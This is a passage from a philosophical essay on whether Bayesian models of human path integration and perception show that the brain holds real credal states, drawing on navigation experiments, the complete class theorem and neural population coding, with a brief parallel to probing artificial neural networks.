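# Internal representations in Bayesian explanations of behaviour and in probed neural networks

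## How a Bayesian model explains behaviour, and what counts as a representation

Cognitive scientists use Bayesian models to explain how people and other animals perceive, move and navigate when their information is uncertain. In these mathematical models, the mind, or a part of it such as the visual system, assigns probabilities to possible states of the world and has a rule for revising them when evidence arrives. The framework is named after the eighteenth-century minister Thomas Bayes, but Pierre-Simon Laplace first set it out systematically. It began as a theory of how people ought to reason. In *Bayesian Models of the Mind*, the philosopher Michael Rescorla (2024) describes how cognitive scientists have since come to use it as an account of what minds actually do.

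Anyone who takes a Bayesian model of behaviour literally is committed to claims about what goes on inside a head. If the visual system gives a high probability to the hypothesis that its owner is moving slowly, then it has an internal state about the owner's speed, and the hypothesis is right or wrong depending on how fast the owner is moving. Philosophers disagree about whether to take the models this way. Rescorla does, and he counts W. V. Quine, Paul Churchland and Stephen Stich among his opponents. A related dispute concerns artificial neural networks. Researchers find patterns in a network's internal numbers that correlate with some property of its input, and report that the network "represents" that property. Both disputes are hard to judge without an example of a Bayesian explanation, and a single experiment on navigation is enough to provide one.

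### Credence and Bayes' theorem

The central notion is credence, a degree of belief expressed as a number. Credences are subjective and need not match anything in the world. In Rescorla's example, a biased coin has an objective chance of 0.3 of landing heads, but someone who mistakes it for a fair coin has a credence of 0.5 in heads. Bayesians do require a person's credences to follow the rules of probability: each must lie between 0 and 1, the whole set of possibilities must have credence 1, and the credence that either of two incompatible hypotheses is true must equal the sum of the credences in each.

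Bayes' theorem relates credences before and after some evidence. With H for a hypothesis and E for the evidence, it runs:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

Here P(H) is the prior, the credence in H before the evidence. P(E | H) is the likelihood, the probability of the evidence if H is true. P(H | E) is the posterior, the credence in H after the evidence. P(E) is the probability of the evidence averaged over all the hypotheses, weighted by their priors. Dividing by it makes the posteriors add up to 1.

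Suppose a passenger in a boat is moving at either 1 or 2 metres per second, and starts with priors of 0.7 for the slower speed and 0.3 for the faster. The passenger sees the water stream past in a way that has a probability of 0.2 at the slower speed and 0.6 at the faster. Multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives 0.14 and 0.18, which sum to 0.32, so the posteriors are about 0.44 and 0.56. The passenger ends up only slightly inclined towards the faster speed, even though the evidence favoured it by three to one, because the slower speed had the higher prior.

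The theorem follows from the axioms of probability and the definition of conditional probability, and nobody disputes it. A Bayesian model of the mind adds the empirical claim that, on receiving E, the system replaces P(H) with P(H | E), or comes close to doing so. Philosophers call this rule conditionalization. In *Bayesian Models*, an interview with the online magazine 3:16, Rescorla argues for stating the rule so that E may be false, since agents sometimes take false things for evidence and a descriptive theory has to cover those cases too. An assignment of credences to hypotheses, whether a prior or a posterior, is a credal state. Philosophers dispute whether the systems that the models describe have credal states and, if so, what those states are like.

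### Steering to a remembered target

Path integration means keeping track of one's position by adding up one's own movements. Lakshminarasimhan, Petsalis and colleagues (2018) studied it in *A Dynamic Bayesian Observer Model Reveals Origins of Bias in Visual Path Integration*. Participants used a joystick to steer through a virtual environment to the place where a target had briefly appeared. To judge how far they had moved, they had only optic flow, the streaming of visual texture past a moving observer. They generally went too far and turned too much.

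This kind of overshoot suggests that the traveller's running total of distance is less than the distance covered. This could happen in at least two ways. The person may underestimate speed from moment to moment and add up the low estimates accurately, or may estimate speed correctly but lose some of the running total along the way. Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues compared these two explanations, using a Bayesian model for the first.

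A simplified version, with invented numbers, shows how the model works. Let the prior over speed be a bell curve (a Gaussian) centred on zero with a standard deviation of 2 metres per second, negative values standing for backward motion. Such a prior is called a slow-speed prior, since it gives slow movement more credence than fast. Let the visual system take a measurement m of the true speed v, correct on average but subject to Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1. By Bayes' theorem the posterior is proportional to the prior times the likelihood:

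exp(−v²/8) × exp(−(m − v)²/2)

Posterior credence is highest at the speed where the slope of its logarithm is zero. This gives v/4 = m − v, so v = 0.8m. In general, the measurement's weight is the variance of the prior divided by the sum of the two variances, and the prior's centre gets the remaining weight. Here the measurement's weight is 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8, and the prior's centre, zero, gets 0.2.

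A person who moves at 1 metre per second will therefore estimate 0.8 on average. If the remembered target lies 4 metres away, the running total reaches 4 after five seconds, when the person has travelled 5 metres. If the optic flow is less informative, so that the noise has a standard deviation of 2, the weight falls to 4/(4 + 4) = 0.5. The estimate then falls to 0.5 metres per second, and the person travels 8 metres before the total reaches 4. Similarly, a prior that favours slow rotation makes people underestimate how far they have turned, so they turn too much.

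In this model, the overshoot results from a sensible way of estimating speed, not from a malfunction. Averaged over all the speeds in the prior, weighted by probability, the shrunken estimate has a mean squared error of 0.8, compared with 1 for the raw measurement. So if slow speeds really are as common as the prior implies, a system will be more accurate on average if it shrinks its measurements. Shrinking also biases the estimate at every speed other than zero, and the overshoot is that bias summed over a journey.

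### The leaky integrator

The rival explanation, the leaky-integrator model, needs no prior. As Hülemeier and Lappe (2023) describe it, two parameters determine how a stored distance changes as a person moves. The gain factor k converts optic flow into a speed, and the leak rate α sets how much of the stored distance is lost. When the stored distance is the distance from the start, each small step adds k times the step's length and removes α times the step's length times the distance already stored.

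If k = 1, so that the speed estimate is unbiased, and the leak is 0.1 per metre, the store holds 10 × (1 − e^(−0.1x)) after x metres. It reaches 4 after about 5.1 metres, so the leaky integrator produces nearly the same overshoot as the slow-speed prior in the first case. No amount of data from that condition alone would do much to distinguish the two models.

The two explanations predict different overshoots when the quality of the optic flow changes. In the leaky model, poorer flow scatters the stopping points more widely, but the speed estimate stays correct on average and the integrator leaks at the same rate, so the typical overshoot should stay at about 5.1 metres. With the slow-speed prior, it should grow to 8 metres. Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues therefore varied the reliability of the optic flow. They tested both explanations in a framework that assumes people stop where they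 expect the most reward, and found that the slow-speed prior accounted for the biases better than imperfect integration did.

A leaky integrator with hardly any leak could reproduce the Bayesian predictions exactly if its gain, k, fell from 0.8 to 0.5 as the flow got worse. But the gain would then be a free parameter that the modeller sets for each condition, whereas in the Bayesian model the weight follows from the two variances. The Bayesian model therefore predicts which way the bias will move, and by how much once the variances are known. Still, a mechanism could have the right gains without containing anything that looks like a prior.

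Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues also derived a less obvious prediction. A traveller's uncertainty about his position grows over a journey, and if reward depends on stopping inside a small zone, he should stop where his credence that he is inside it is highest. This point is somewhat short of where his best estimate reaches the target, because going further also spreads his credence over a wider range of positions. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the standard deviation of his position estimate is a quarter of the distance he believes he has covered. The best stopping point is then at about 94% of the target distance by his reckoning. Since he takes his speed to be 0.8 times its true value, he has really covered about 118% of the target distance and has gone too far. If the standard deviation on a much longer path is three quarters of the believed distance, the best stopping point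 is at about 71% by his reckoning and 89% in fact, so he stops short of the target.

So the bias should reverse at long distances, and the experiment confirmed that it does. The reversal comes more from growing uncertainty and its effect on expected reward than from the prior, and it is evidence that people's steering takes account of how unsure they are of their own position. A running total without any measure of its own uncertainty could not produce the reversal in this way, so the reversal may well be the more interesting of the two results for the question of internal credal states.

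### Whether later studies support the slow-speed prior

Hülemeier and Lappe note that in other experiments on path integration, people underestimate the distance they have travelled, and that the underestimation increases with distance in both real and virtual environments. With a fixed level of noise, a slow-speed prior alone makes people underestimate by a constant proportion, so a person with a weight of 0.8 estimates 3.2 metres after travelling 4 and 16 metres after travelling 20. With the leak in the example above, the estimates are 3.3 metres after 4 but only 8.6 after 20. Judgements of distance over long paths therefore still give the leaky integrator some support, despite the steering experiment.

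Stangl, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2020) made the most thorough later attempt to separate the sources of error, in *Sources of path integration error in young and aging humans*. Their participants wore a virtual-reality headset and physically walked ten curved paths, holding a stick that an experimenter used to guide them. At four points on each path they stopped, said how far away the start was, and turned to face it. The researchers fitted a model that included several possible sources of error at once: a leak, a bias in the gain on velocity, an additive bias, accumulating noise, and noise in the report. The dominant source was unbiased accumulating noise. This noise grew with the distance travelled rather than the time elapsed, so Stangl and colleagues infer that it enters with the velocity signal rather than arising in the integrator.

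Stangl and colleagues also report that their full model outperformed the closest analogue of the leading leaky-integrator model by 36,303 points for young adults on the Bayesian information criterion, a score that penalises a model for extra parameters. A difference well above 10 already counts as very strong evidence. Much of the margin seems to come from the treatment of noise. The losing model lacked both reporting noise and accumulating noise, and removing reporting noise alone from the full model worsened its score by 27,103 points. The full model also contains a leak, so the margin is not decisive evidence against one.

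The study also does not bear very directly on the slow-speed prior. Within a single level of cue quality, a prior that shrinks every speed by a fifth and a miscalibrated gain of 0.8 would fit the data equally well. The researchers also used straight walks of 2, 6 and 10 metres to correct for each participant's habits in putting distances into words. If a participant underestimated all distances in the same proportion, that correction would presumably remove the underestimate too. And because walking supplies signals from the muscles and the inner ear, the velocity measurement should be better than it is from vision alone, so the Bayesian model predicts a smaller bias. The study does lend support to a premise that the Bayesian model needs, that the velocity signal is noisy enough to matter.

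Errors in homing tasks are hard to explain by a slow-speed prior alone. Harootonian, Wilson and colleagues (2020), in *Path integration in large-scale space and with novel geometries*, guided people along two sides of a triangle on a treadmill that allows walking in any direction, then had them find their own way back to the start. People turned too far and walked too short a distance, and the shortfall increased with the distance walked. A slow-speed prior that applied equally throughout would produce no error in distance, at least along a straight line out and back. Someone who estimates a 10-metre outward walk as 8 metres will also walk 10 metres back before estimating 8. The shortfall therefore requires something that affects the two parts of the journey differently, such as a leak in the remembered distance to the goal. Chrastil and Warren (2021), in *Executing the Homebound Path Is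 a Major Source of Error in Homing by Path Integration*, tested a model that attributes all the error to encoding by separately measuring people's errors in reproducing distances and angles. They conclude that carrying out the return is itself a major source of error, so the errors need not come from encoding the outward path.

Two more recent studies show how easy it is to mistake a bias in behaviour for a bias in what a person believes. In *A linear perception-action mapping accounts for response range-dependent biases in heading estimation from optic flow* (2025), participants judged the direction in which they were moving. Although the visual stimuli were identical, participants went from underestimating their heading to overestimating it as the range of available responses widened. The researchers model perception with a Bayesian observer and add a linear mapping from percept to response.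 A joystick presumably involves its own mapping. *Uncovering persistent biases in human path integration by separating left and right trials* (2026) reports that individuals have their own left or right biases when they navigate on a desktop computer by optic flow alone. A prior centred on zero cannot explain these biases because it shrinks left and right turns alike. Giving each person a prior with its own centre would only restate the data, unless something independent fixes that centre.

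None of these studies was designed to repeat the decisive step of the 2018 experiment, which was to vary the reliability of the optic flow and see whether the overshoot changed with it. The slow-speed prior is thus a well-supported explanation of errors in one kind of task, active steering by vision alone, but doubtful as a general theory of errors in path integration. The philosophical question is what we would learn about the inside of the head if a model of this form did succeed, so it still arises despite these doubts.

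### Accuracy conditions, vehicles and contents

In the interview with 3:16, Rescorla defines a mental representation as a type of mental state that can be assessed as veridical or non-veridical, that is, as accurate or inaccurate. The state's accuracy condition is what the world must be like for it to be accurate. In the worked example, the visual system estimates the person's speed as 0.8 metres per second. The estimate's accuracy condition is that the person is moving at that speed. The person is moving at 1 metre per second, so the estimate is inaccurate. Rescorla observes that the notion of a perceptual illusion presupposes something like this, since an illusion requires both a way things seem and a way they are.

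This notion is demanding because it requires that a representation can be wrong. The width of a tree ring varies with that year's rainfall, and scientists sometimes say that the ring "represents" the rainfall. If insects strip the tree in a wet year, the ring will be narrow and a scientist may wrongly infer a drought, but the tree has made no mistake. Scientists often use "representation" in this weaker sense, for any state that varies reliably with something else, and mixing up the two senses causes a good deal of confusion. Reliable variation may be part of what gives a state its accuracy condition, but it is not itself an accuracy condition.

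Credences fit the definition a little awkwardly. A credence of 0.3 in the hypothesis that one's speed lies between 0.7 and 0.9 metres per second is not itself true or false. Rescorla answers that the hypothesis is true or false, and that the credal state is representational because it attaches a number to that hypothesis. This seems good enough for most purposes. Credal states can also be more or less accurate, since a credence of 0.9 in a true hypothesis is closer to the truth than a credence of 0.2. Rescorla extends the definition further, to the goals of the motor system, which may be fulfilled or thwarted. This use is looser, since it would be odd to call a person's goal inaccurate because they have not yet reached the target.

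The vehicle of a representation is the physical state that does the representing, such as a pattern of firing in a group of neurons or the position of a needle on a dial. The content is what the vehicle conveys about the world, for instance that the speed is 80 kilometres per hour. Different vehicles can have the same content, as when a needle and a row of lit digits show the same speed. The same type of vehicle can also have different contents. For example, a needle in the same position can mean 80 kilometres per hour on one dial and 80 miles per hour on another. So even a complete physical description of a vehicle may not be enough to determine its content.

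The slow-speed prior shows why one should distinguish content from vehicle. Its content is that slow speeds are more probable than fast ones, but the model doesn't specify its vehicle. There might be a group of neurons whose activity encodes the prior and that the brain uses each time it estimates a speed. Or the prior might have no separate vehicle and be implicit in the strengths of the connections that turn optic flow into an estimate. Whether one should say in the second case that the system *has* a prior is contested.

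### Two questions about a successful model

Two questions follow, and people often confuse them. The first is whether the states that the model posits exist. A device could match the simplified Bayesian model's stopping points exactly by multiplying each measurement of speed by 0.8 when the flow is good and by 0.5 when it is poor, then adding up the results. It would contain speed estimates, but no distribution of credences over possible speeds and no step that combines a prior with a likelihood. Instrumentalists about Bayesian models hold that success in predicting behaviour gives reason to believe only that the system behaves as if it were Bayesian. Realists such as Rescorla hold that a model's explanatory success gives good reason to believe that it describes actual states and processes at least approximately accurately. They can point to experiments in which training alters a person's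 prior. One difficulty for realists is that the theory leaves credence undefined. Rescorla acknowledges that contemporary Bayesians mostly take the notion as primitive and give no non-circular conditions for an agent to have one credence rather than another.

The other question is whether the posited states, if they exist, are about the world. Even if researchers found quantities in the navigator's brain that combine as the Bayesian formula requires, they could still ask what makes one of them an estimate of *speed*, accurate only if it matches how fast the traveller is moving over the ground, rather than just a number in a computation. The philosopher Frances Egan regards this content as a gloss that theorists add to a mathematical description that explains the behaviour without it. Representationalists hold that the content is part of the explanation.

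Someone can accept that an internal state exists and still doubt that it is about anything. The reverse is hard to make sense of for any particular state, since a state that does not exist is not about anything. The word "instrumentalism" can obscure this distinction between existence and aboutness. In the interview, Rescorla applies it to the view that talk of representational states is merely a useful way of talking, which is a view about representation. An instrumentalist about Bayesian models in particular could accept that the brain is full of representations, including the multiplying device's speed estimates, and deny only that any of them are credal states.

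Both questions also apply to artificial neural networks. An artificial neural network is a computer program built from many simple units, typically arranged in successive layers. Each unit multiplies each number it receives from the previous layer by a weight, adds the products, and applies a fixed function to the sum. The result goes to the next layer. Training adjusts the weights in many small steps until the last layer produces good outputs. The numbers that the units produce for a given input are called activations, and they are the natural candidates for vehicles. We know they exist because a researcher can read and change any of them, which is far more than anyone can do with a brain. But a researcher who had every activation in a network that steers a simulated traveller would still not know whether anything in them functions as a prior, or whether some pattern in them is about the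 traveller's speed and could be wrong about it.

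## Do successful Bayesian models show that the posited internal states exist?

### From explanatory success to approximate truth

Rescorla bases his realism about Bayesian models on the same reasoning that leads physicists to believe in electrons. Nobody has seen an electron, but theories that posit them explain so much. *How does Bayesian reverse-engineering work?* (Zednik and Jäkel, 2014) compares this reasoning with the "no-miracles" argument for scientific realism, which says that it would be a miracle for a false theory to make such accurate predictions.

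Most instrumentalists about Bayesian models accept such reasoning in physics but resist it here, partly because many different procedures can compute the same function. Matteo Colombo and Peggy Seriès, in *Bayes in the Brain* (2012), grant that a model's predictive success can motivate researchers to look for its cause, but deny that this success commits anyone to a specific claim about neurons. Zednik and Jäkel, for example, describe three algorithms from artificial intelligence that researchers have used to explain how people sort objects into categories. All three approximate the Bayesian model, but none needs an explicit store of every hypothesis with its probability, or applies Bayes' theorem to such a store. The algorithm that best suited the human data, the particle filter, keeps a limited collection of candidate hypotheses and revises it as new objects arrive.

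Rescorla's realism is compatible with the particle filter. He holds that priors and posteriors are real mental states that come causally between input and output, and that the transitions between them are at least approximately Bayesian. He does not hold that the brain lists probabilities one by one, which would be impossible for a continuous quantity such as speed because there are infinitely many intervals, each with its own credence. Some human errors look like by-products of an approximation. When people estimate a distance just after seeing a random number, their estimates shift towards that number, an effect called anchoring. Rescorla cites a model by Lieder and colleagues (2018) in which the mind starts from the random number and draws a series of samples that move towards the Bayesian answer. If it stops early, the starting point still influences the estimate, which would explain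 why time pressure makes anchoring stronger.

The philosopher Nico Orlandi raises a different objection in *The Innocent Eye* (2014). Orlandi accepts that something in the visual system favours some interpretations over others, but regards it as a bias built into the wiring, which the system does not represent. A bathroom scale that reads two kilograms low is biased, and one could describe it as if it expected people to be light, but it has no state that is about people's weights in general. Orlandi also complains that Bayesian models posit priors without explaining where they come from. Rescorla has a good reply, which is that a theory can be incomplete and still explanatory, since Darwin explained a great deal by inheritance without knowing how inheritance works. But this reply does not show that a prior is more than a fixed bias like the scale's. To show that, a realist needs evidence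 of how the prior behaves when circumstances change.

It is also unclear what a successful model describes. Williams and Drayson point out in *Realism and instrumentalism in Bayesian cognitive science* that a model can be explanatory even if it describes only the relation between inputs and outputs. For example, biologists explain why some cicadas have life cycles of a prime number of years by showing that such cycles overlap least with those of other species. This explanation doesn't imply that cicadas know about primes. Similarly, someone could believe that a Bayesian model correctly describes what the visual system achieves, and why that is useful, without taking a view on the mechanism. This form of realism is broader than Rescorla's. If it is enough to explain why the model predicts well, the claim that internal credal states exist needs separate support.

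### The pea plants

Ned Block, in *The Border Between Seeing and Thinking* (2023), gives an evolutionary reason to doubt that successful Bayesian models show that the posited internal states exist. Organisms benefit from behaving in line with Bayesian norms, so natural selection will tend to produce that behaviour. But the mechanism behind it need not represent probabilities, as Block illustrates with the example of a plant.

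Dener, Kacelnik and Shemesh (2016), in *Pea Plants Show Risk Sensitivity*, split the roots of each pea plant between two pots with the same average level of nutrients, one constant and the other variable. When the average was high, the plants grew more roots in the constant pot. When it was low, they grew more in the variable one. Risk sensitivity theory, which biologists have mostly applied to animals, predicts this kind of switch. A bird that needs ten seeds to survive the night should gamble on getting either four or twelve rather than take a certain eight, but it should take a certain twelve rather than gamble on eight or sixteen. The pea plants behave as if they had estimated the mean and variance in each pot and chosen accordingly. Block thinks we can be fairly sure that they made no such estimates, because they have no nervous system, and he sees no guarantee that our perceptual systems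 are different.

A simple mechanism could produce the switch. Suppose that each extra unit of nutrient adds more root growth than the last at low levels, and less than the last at high levels. Nutrient levels of 0, 1 and 2 might give growth of 0, 1 and 4, while levels of 4, 5 and 6 give 8, 9.5 and 10. In poor soil, a constant level of 1 then gives growth of 1, while alternating between 0 and 2 gives an average of 2. In rich soil, a constant level of 5 gives 9.5, while alternating between 4 and 6 gives an average of 9. These numbers are invented, but Dener and colleagues say that non-linear effects of nitrogen may explain some of their results, without any mechanism that evolved to cope with variance.

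Rescorla agrees that the plants have no credences. He replies that the mean and variance of the nutrient level are objective facts about the pots, and that a system can respond to such facts without assigning probabilities. One could build a machine that responds to how often a biased coin lands heads, and there would be no reason to think it had credences about the coin. No one has proposed a Bayesian model of root growth with a definite prior and likelihood, so a realist has no explanatory success to account for. The dead-reckoning model, by contrast, predicts that people overshoot more when optic flow is poor and that they undershoot distant targets.

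This seems right about the plants, but it makes the realist inference more demanding than it first looked. Behaviour that fits a rational norm no longer supports realism by itself. The support has to come from a detailed model that explains several effects better than its rivals do. Rescorla claims that the best Bayesian models have no comparable rivals.

Colombo, Elkin and Hartmann (2018), in *Being Realist about Bayes, and the Predictive Processing Theory of Mind*, think that psychologists have hardly looked for alternatives to Bayesian models. They list other formal theories of uncertainty that researchers could use. In the theory of imprecise probability, a degree of belief can be a range such as 0.4 to 0.6. In Dempster–Shafer theory, some belief can attach to "red or green" without being divided between the two colours. Colombo and colleagues argue that the Bayesian approach is not simpler,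 more unifying or more rational than these alternatives, and recommend agnosticism about whether its models are true. Rescorla could answer that these theories are frameworks and not yet models, and that nobody has used imprecise probabilities to predict the overshoot. Even if someone did, a realist about imprecise probabilities would still believe in graded internal states of uncertainty, and would disagree with Rescorla only about the rules that govern them.

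Jones and Love (2011), in *Bayesian Fundamentalism or Enlightenment?*, make a complaint that I find harder to dismiss on Rescorla's behalf.

 

Critics say that modellers seldom base their assumptions about the environment on measurements and seldom compare several Bayesian models of the same task. A modeller who is free to choose the prior can fit a Bayesian model to a good deal of behaviour that did not come from a prior.

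### What choices leave undetermined

The freedom is greater than it may appear, because a choice depends on costs as well as credences. A Bayesian agent with evidence E picks the action a with the lowest expected cost, which is proportional to the sum, over all hypotheses H, of

P(E | H) × P(H) × C(a, H)

where C(a, H) is the cost of doing a if H is true. The prior and the cost enter only as a product. Take the boat passenger from the previous section, who had credences of 0.7 in the slower speed and 0.3 in the faster, and suppose that every wrong answer costs 1. A second passenger has credences of 0.5 and 0.5, but loses 1.4 by a wrong answer when the speed is slow and 0.6 when it is fast. The products are 0.7 and 0.3 for both passengers, so they will give the same answers whatever evidence they receive. An observer who sees only their answers cannot tell which of them expects to move slowly.

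Psychologists usually deal with this by assuming a cost function and inferring the prior. In *People's cost functions in sensorimotor decision-making reveal complex effort costs*, Niehues, Straub and Rothkopf (2026) note that Bayesian models very often assume Gaussian priors and costs that grow with the square of the error, although several earlier studies suggest other shapes. If effort is among the costs, as their title indicates, researchers who leave it out of a model may attribute its effects to the prior.

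Abraham Wald's complete class theorem, which he proved in the 1940s, makes the difficulty more general. It belongs to statistical decision theory, of which Bayesian decision theory is a special case, as Maloney explains in *Statistical Decision Theory and Biological Vision*. A decision problem specifies the possible states of the world, the available actions, a number for how bad each action is in each state (its loss), and the probability of each observation in each state. A decision rule assigns an action to every possible observation. A rule is admissible if no other rule has an average loss at least as low in every state and lower in at least one. In the simplest version of the theorem, the number of states is finite and the decision-maker may choose between rules at random. Every admissible rule then minimises expected loss for some prior, so it has a Bayesian description.

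When there are two states, a graph shows why. Each rule is a point, with its average loss in the first state on the horizontal axis and its average loss in the second on the vertical. Choosing between two rules by lottery gives the points on the straight line between them, so all the points together form a region without dents. The admissible rules lie on its lower-left edge, where reducing one loss means raising the other. A straight line can be drawn through any point on that edge without cutting into the region, and the line's slope gives the ratio of the two prior probabilities.

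With infinitely many states, the theorem needs stronger assumptions, typically that the set of states is compact (roughly, closed and bounded) and that average loss varies continuously across it. Otherwise some admissible rules are Bayesian only in the limit. For example, if speed could take any value and loss were squared error, using each noisy measurement as the estimate would be admissible. No prior yields exactly that rule, but a wide enough Gaussian prior yields one as close to it as one likes.

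So if evolution or training eliminated every wasteful rule from a system, the system would fit some Bayesian description (or a limit of them) whatever it was like inside. The theorem does not establish instrumentalism, and it does not apply to the many human decisions that are not admissible. It also supplies a prior for only one task with one loss function. Two rules that are each admissible in their own task may require different priors, even when both tasks concern the same quantity. Realists can therefore look for a prior that stays the same across tasks. In *Cognitive Tomography Reveals Complex, Task-Independent Mental Representations*, Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2013) inferred people's priors from their responses and reported that the same priors served more than one task. That is better evidence for realism than a good fit in a single task, which the theorem already leads us to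 expect.

### Priors that change with experience

Rescorla's most distinctive argument for realism, which he calls the argument from altered priors, is that people's perception changes as it would if they had priors and revised them to match the environment. People perceive shape differently after they see stimuli that indicate an unusual direction of lighting, and they perceive motion differently after they see fast-moving stimuli.

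In his main example, an experiment by Frederike Petzschner and Stefan Glasauer (2011), participants reproduced distances in virtual reality, and their estimates were biased towards the average of the distances they had recently experienced. Suppose a person's estimate is a weighted average, with a weight of 0.8 on the measured distance and 0.2 on the centre of the prior. If most distances in a session are around 10 metres, the person will judge 12 metres to be 11.6. If most are around 20 metres, the same person will judge 12 metres to be 13.6. Because the bias changes with the session, it cannot be a fixed bias in the brain's wiring.

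Block replied in 2018 that whatever simulates the effect of a prior might also simulate the effect of changing that prior. Rescorla accepts that this is possible, but says that only a rival explanation can defeat an argument to the best explanation, and that Block has not given one. Reinforcement learning, the obvious candidate, does not suit this experiment. In reinforcement learning, a system adjusts its responses to obtain more reward, but Petzschner and Glasauer gave their participants no feedback apart from a few training trials at the start of a session. Without reward, reinforcement learning would not move the responses towards the new average.

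A simpler alternative, which also needs no reward, is a device that keeps a running average of the distances it has recently measured and gives that average a weight of one fifth in each new estimate. Its estimates would shift towards the centre of the session's distances, as people's do. The device has an internal state that follows the typical distance, so the experiment is evidence against an instrumentalist who denies that anything inside corresponds to the prior's centre. But the running average is a single number that assigns no credences to distances and does not determine how much weight past distances should have.

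The better test is whether the pull towards the average varies with the quality of the evidence. *Sensory reliability takes priority over the central tendency effect*, published in November 2025, reports that it does. The pull was stronger for sounds when people judged positions or lengths in space, and stronger for sights when they judged durations. In each case this was the less reliable sense, as a Bayesian would expect. When the researchers mixed sounds and sights in one session, however, the estimates depended more on the sensory context and were not simply drawn to the average of all the stimuli. A realist can say that people have a separate prior for each sense. This may be true, but unless something other than the estimates shows that there are two priors, positing them is the kind of modelling freedom that Jones and Love object to.

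### Recombining what people have learned

Maloney and Mamassian (2009), in *Bayesian decision theory as a model of human visual perception*, argue that near-optimal performance is necessary for the claim that perception is Bayesian inference, but is weak evidence for it. An observer who combines cues in a weighted sum and somehow finds the right weights will do as well as a Bayesian one, and so will a suitable look-up table, which pairs each situation with a response. To distinguish inference from imitation more directly, they suggest testing what happens when familiar parts occur in an unfamiliar combination.

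Suppose a person learns one prior with one set of costs, and a second prior with a second set. The experimenter then presents the first prior with the second set of costs. If the person has separate states for priors and costs, they can combine the ones they need and respond well at once. If they rely on a look-up table, it has no entry for the new combination, so they must learn by trial and error. The same test works with likelihoods in place of costs. It also helps with the two boat passengers, because their different priors will lead to different answers once both face the same new costs.

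The results so far are mixed. In *Bayesian transfer in a complex spatial localization task*, Kiryakova and colleagues (2020) trained people on two priors and two levels of sensory noise, then introduced a noisier level. A Bayesian would immediately rely less on the noisier evidence, but the participants showed no robust transfer. In *Are we really Bayesian?*, Lin, Do and colleagues (2024) review other studies in which people did adjust at once, and note that most of these used priors from long experience or displayed the priors on screen.

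Lin and colleagues measured transfer more precisely. Participants had to guess where a coin had landed in a pond. Five dots represented splashes around it, and participants learned from feedback how widely each thrower's coins scattered. In one version, they learned about an accurate thrower with tightly grouped splashes and an inaccurate thrower with widely scattered ones. They then saw the inaccurate thrower with tightly grouped splashes for the first time, and could see only their accumulated score. By the weighting formula from the navigation example, the centre of the splashes should get a weight of about 0.62 when the inaccurate thrower's splashes are widely scattered, as in training, and about 0.91 when they are tightly grouped.

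The researchers compared each person's change in weighting with the change a Bayesian would make using that person's own estimates of the uncertainties. On a scale from 0 (no transfer) to 1 (full Bayesian transfer), the average was 0.59 for people who had learned the throwers one after the other and 0.46 for those who had learned them together. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant, but the scores were above 0 and below 1 by highly significant margins. In a second experiment, people coped better with a new level of scatter between two familiar levels than with one outside the familiar range, but fell short of the Bayesian prediction in both cases. Both findings held up in separate validation data.

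A score of about one half is hard to explain with either a pure look-up table, which should score 0, or exact Bayesian inference. Misjudged variances cannot explain the shortfall, because the score already allows for each person's own estimates. A crude rule such as "trust tight groups more" would produce some transfer without any prior, and the participants had practised locating the centre of the splashes on its own. The weaker performance outside the familiar range also looks like what a smooth mapping learned from examples would produce. But an approximate Bayesian might show the same pattern, and Lin and colleagues stress that transfer alone does not identify the algorithm.

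Sohn and Jazayeri (2021), in *Validating model-based Bayesian integration using prior–cost metamers*, made use of the fact that different pairs of priors and cost functions can have the same best policy. After people had learned a task, they covertly replaced both the prior and the cost function with a different pair that had the same best policy. Someone who had learned the policy by trial and error would have no reason to change anything, but someone who kept separate models of the prior and the cost would have to relearn both, and might respond differently until they had finished. The results supported the Bayesian strategy in a task that required people to time intervals, but not in one that required them to adjust their movements to a visual rotation, even though earlier researchers had given Bayesian explanations of both. This is perhaps the clearest behavioural evidence that the same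 kind of success can have different causes, and it suggests that one should decide between realism and instrumentalism task by task.

### How neurons could encode credences

If credal states exist, the brain must realise them somehow. Neuroscientists have proposed several ways, and Rescorla says that none is yet well confirmed. In a population code, each neuron has a preferred value of some quantity and fires most when the stimulus has that value. One can treat its spikes as votes for the value. If the neurons' response curves are Gaussian, equally wide and evenly spaced, and their spike counts vary independently in the way statisticians call Poisson, the population encodes a Gaussian distribution with

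mean = Σ rᵢsᵢ / Σ rᵢ  and  variance = w² / Σ rᵢ

Here rᵢ is the spike count of neuron i, sᵢ is its preferred value, and w is the width of the response curves. The mean is the average of the neurons' preferred values, weighted by their spike counts, and the variance shrinks as the total number of spikes grows.

Suppose that three neurons prefer 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres per second and fire 4, 10 and 6 spikes, and that w is 1. The total is 20 spikes, and the distribution has a mean of 1.05 and a variance of 0.05. If each neuron fired half as many spikes, the mean would be the same and the variance would double. To multiply this distribution by a slow-speed prior, the brain could just add 5 spikes from neurons that prefer zero. The 25 spikes would give a mean of 0.84 and a variance of 0.04, which match the result of Bayes' theorem.

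This ease impressed many neuroscientists, who also knew that neurons in sensory areas vary in a roughly Poisson way. Zednik and Jäkel cite Bowers and Davis (2012), who object that this variability also fits several non-Bayesian theories and that those who appeal to it overestimate how common it is. Another problem is that neurons generally fire less to faint images, which are harder to judge, so a low spike count will go with high uncertainty even if no later process treats it as a sign of uncertainty. Showing that the count functions as a variance therefore requires evidence that the brain uses it as one.

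In a sampling code, the brain encodes a distribution by drawing values from it. For example, a neuron's membrane potential might fluctuate so that it spends more time at more probable values. The spread of the fluctuations then encodes the uncertainty. Schutt, Yoo and colleagues (2023) point out that a Bayesian observer must often sum over all the variables that do not matter to a decision, which takes a lot of computation when there are many. A brain that uses samples can avoid this work by ignoring the irrelevant variables in each sample. However, sampling is hard to tell from ordinary noise, because every neuron fluctuates. Fluctuations encode credences only if their spread changes in the right way with the evidence and later processes respond to that spread.

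A prior may have no vehicle of its own. Sohn, Narain and colleagues (2019), in *Bayesian Computation through Cortical Latent Dynamics*, recorded from the frontal cortex of monkeys that had learned to reproduce time intervals from a particular range. They report that the animals' prior warps the "neural representations" of the intervals, meaning patterns of activity that vary with the interval. This is a weaker sense of representation than one that requires an accuracy condition. The warping moves the response towards the middle of the range, and artificial networks trained on the task developed it too. No separate group of neurons here stores the prior and supplies it when a measurement arrives. Orlandi could call the warping a bias in the wiring, while Rescorla could call it an implicit encoding of a prior, since it comes from experience and has the effect that the theory requires. The recordings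 alone do not settle which description is better, and the disagreement may not be entirely about the brain.

### Uncertainty in the visual cortex

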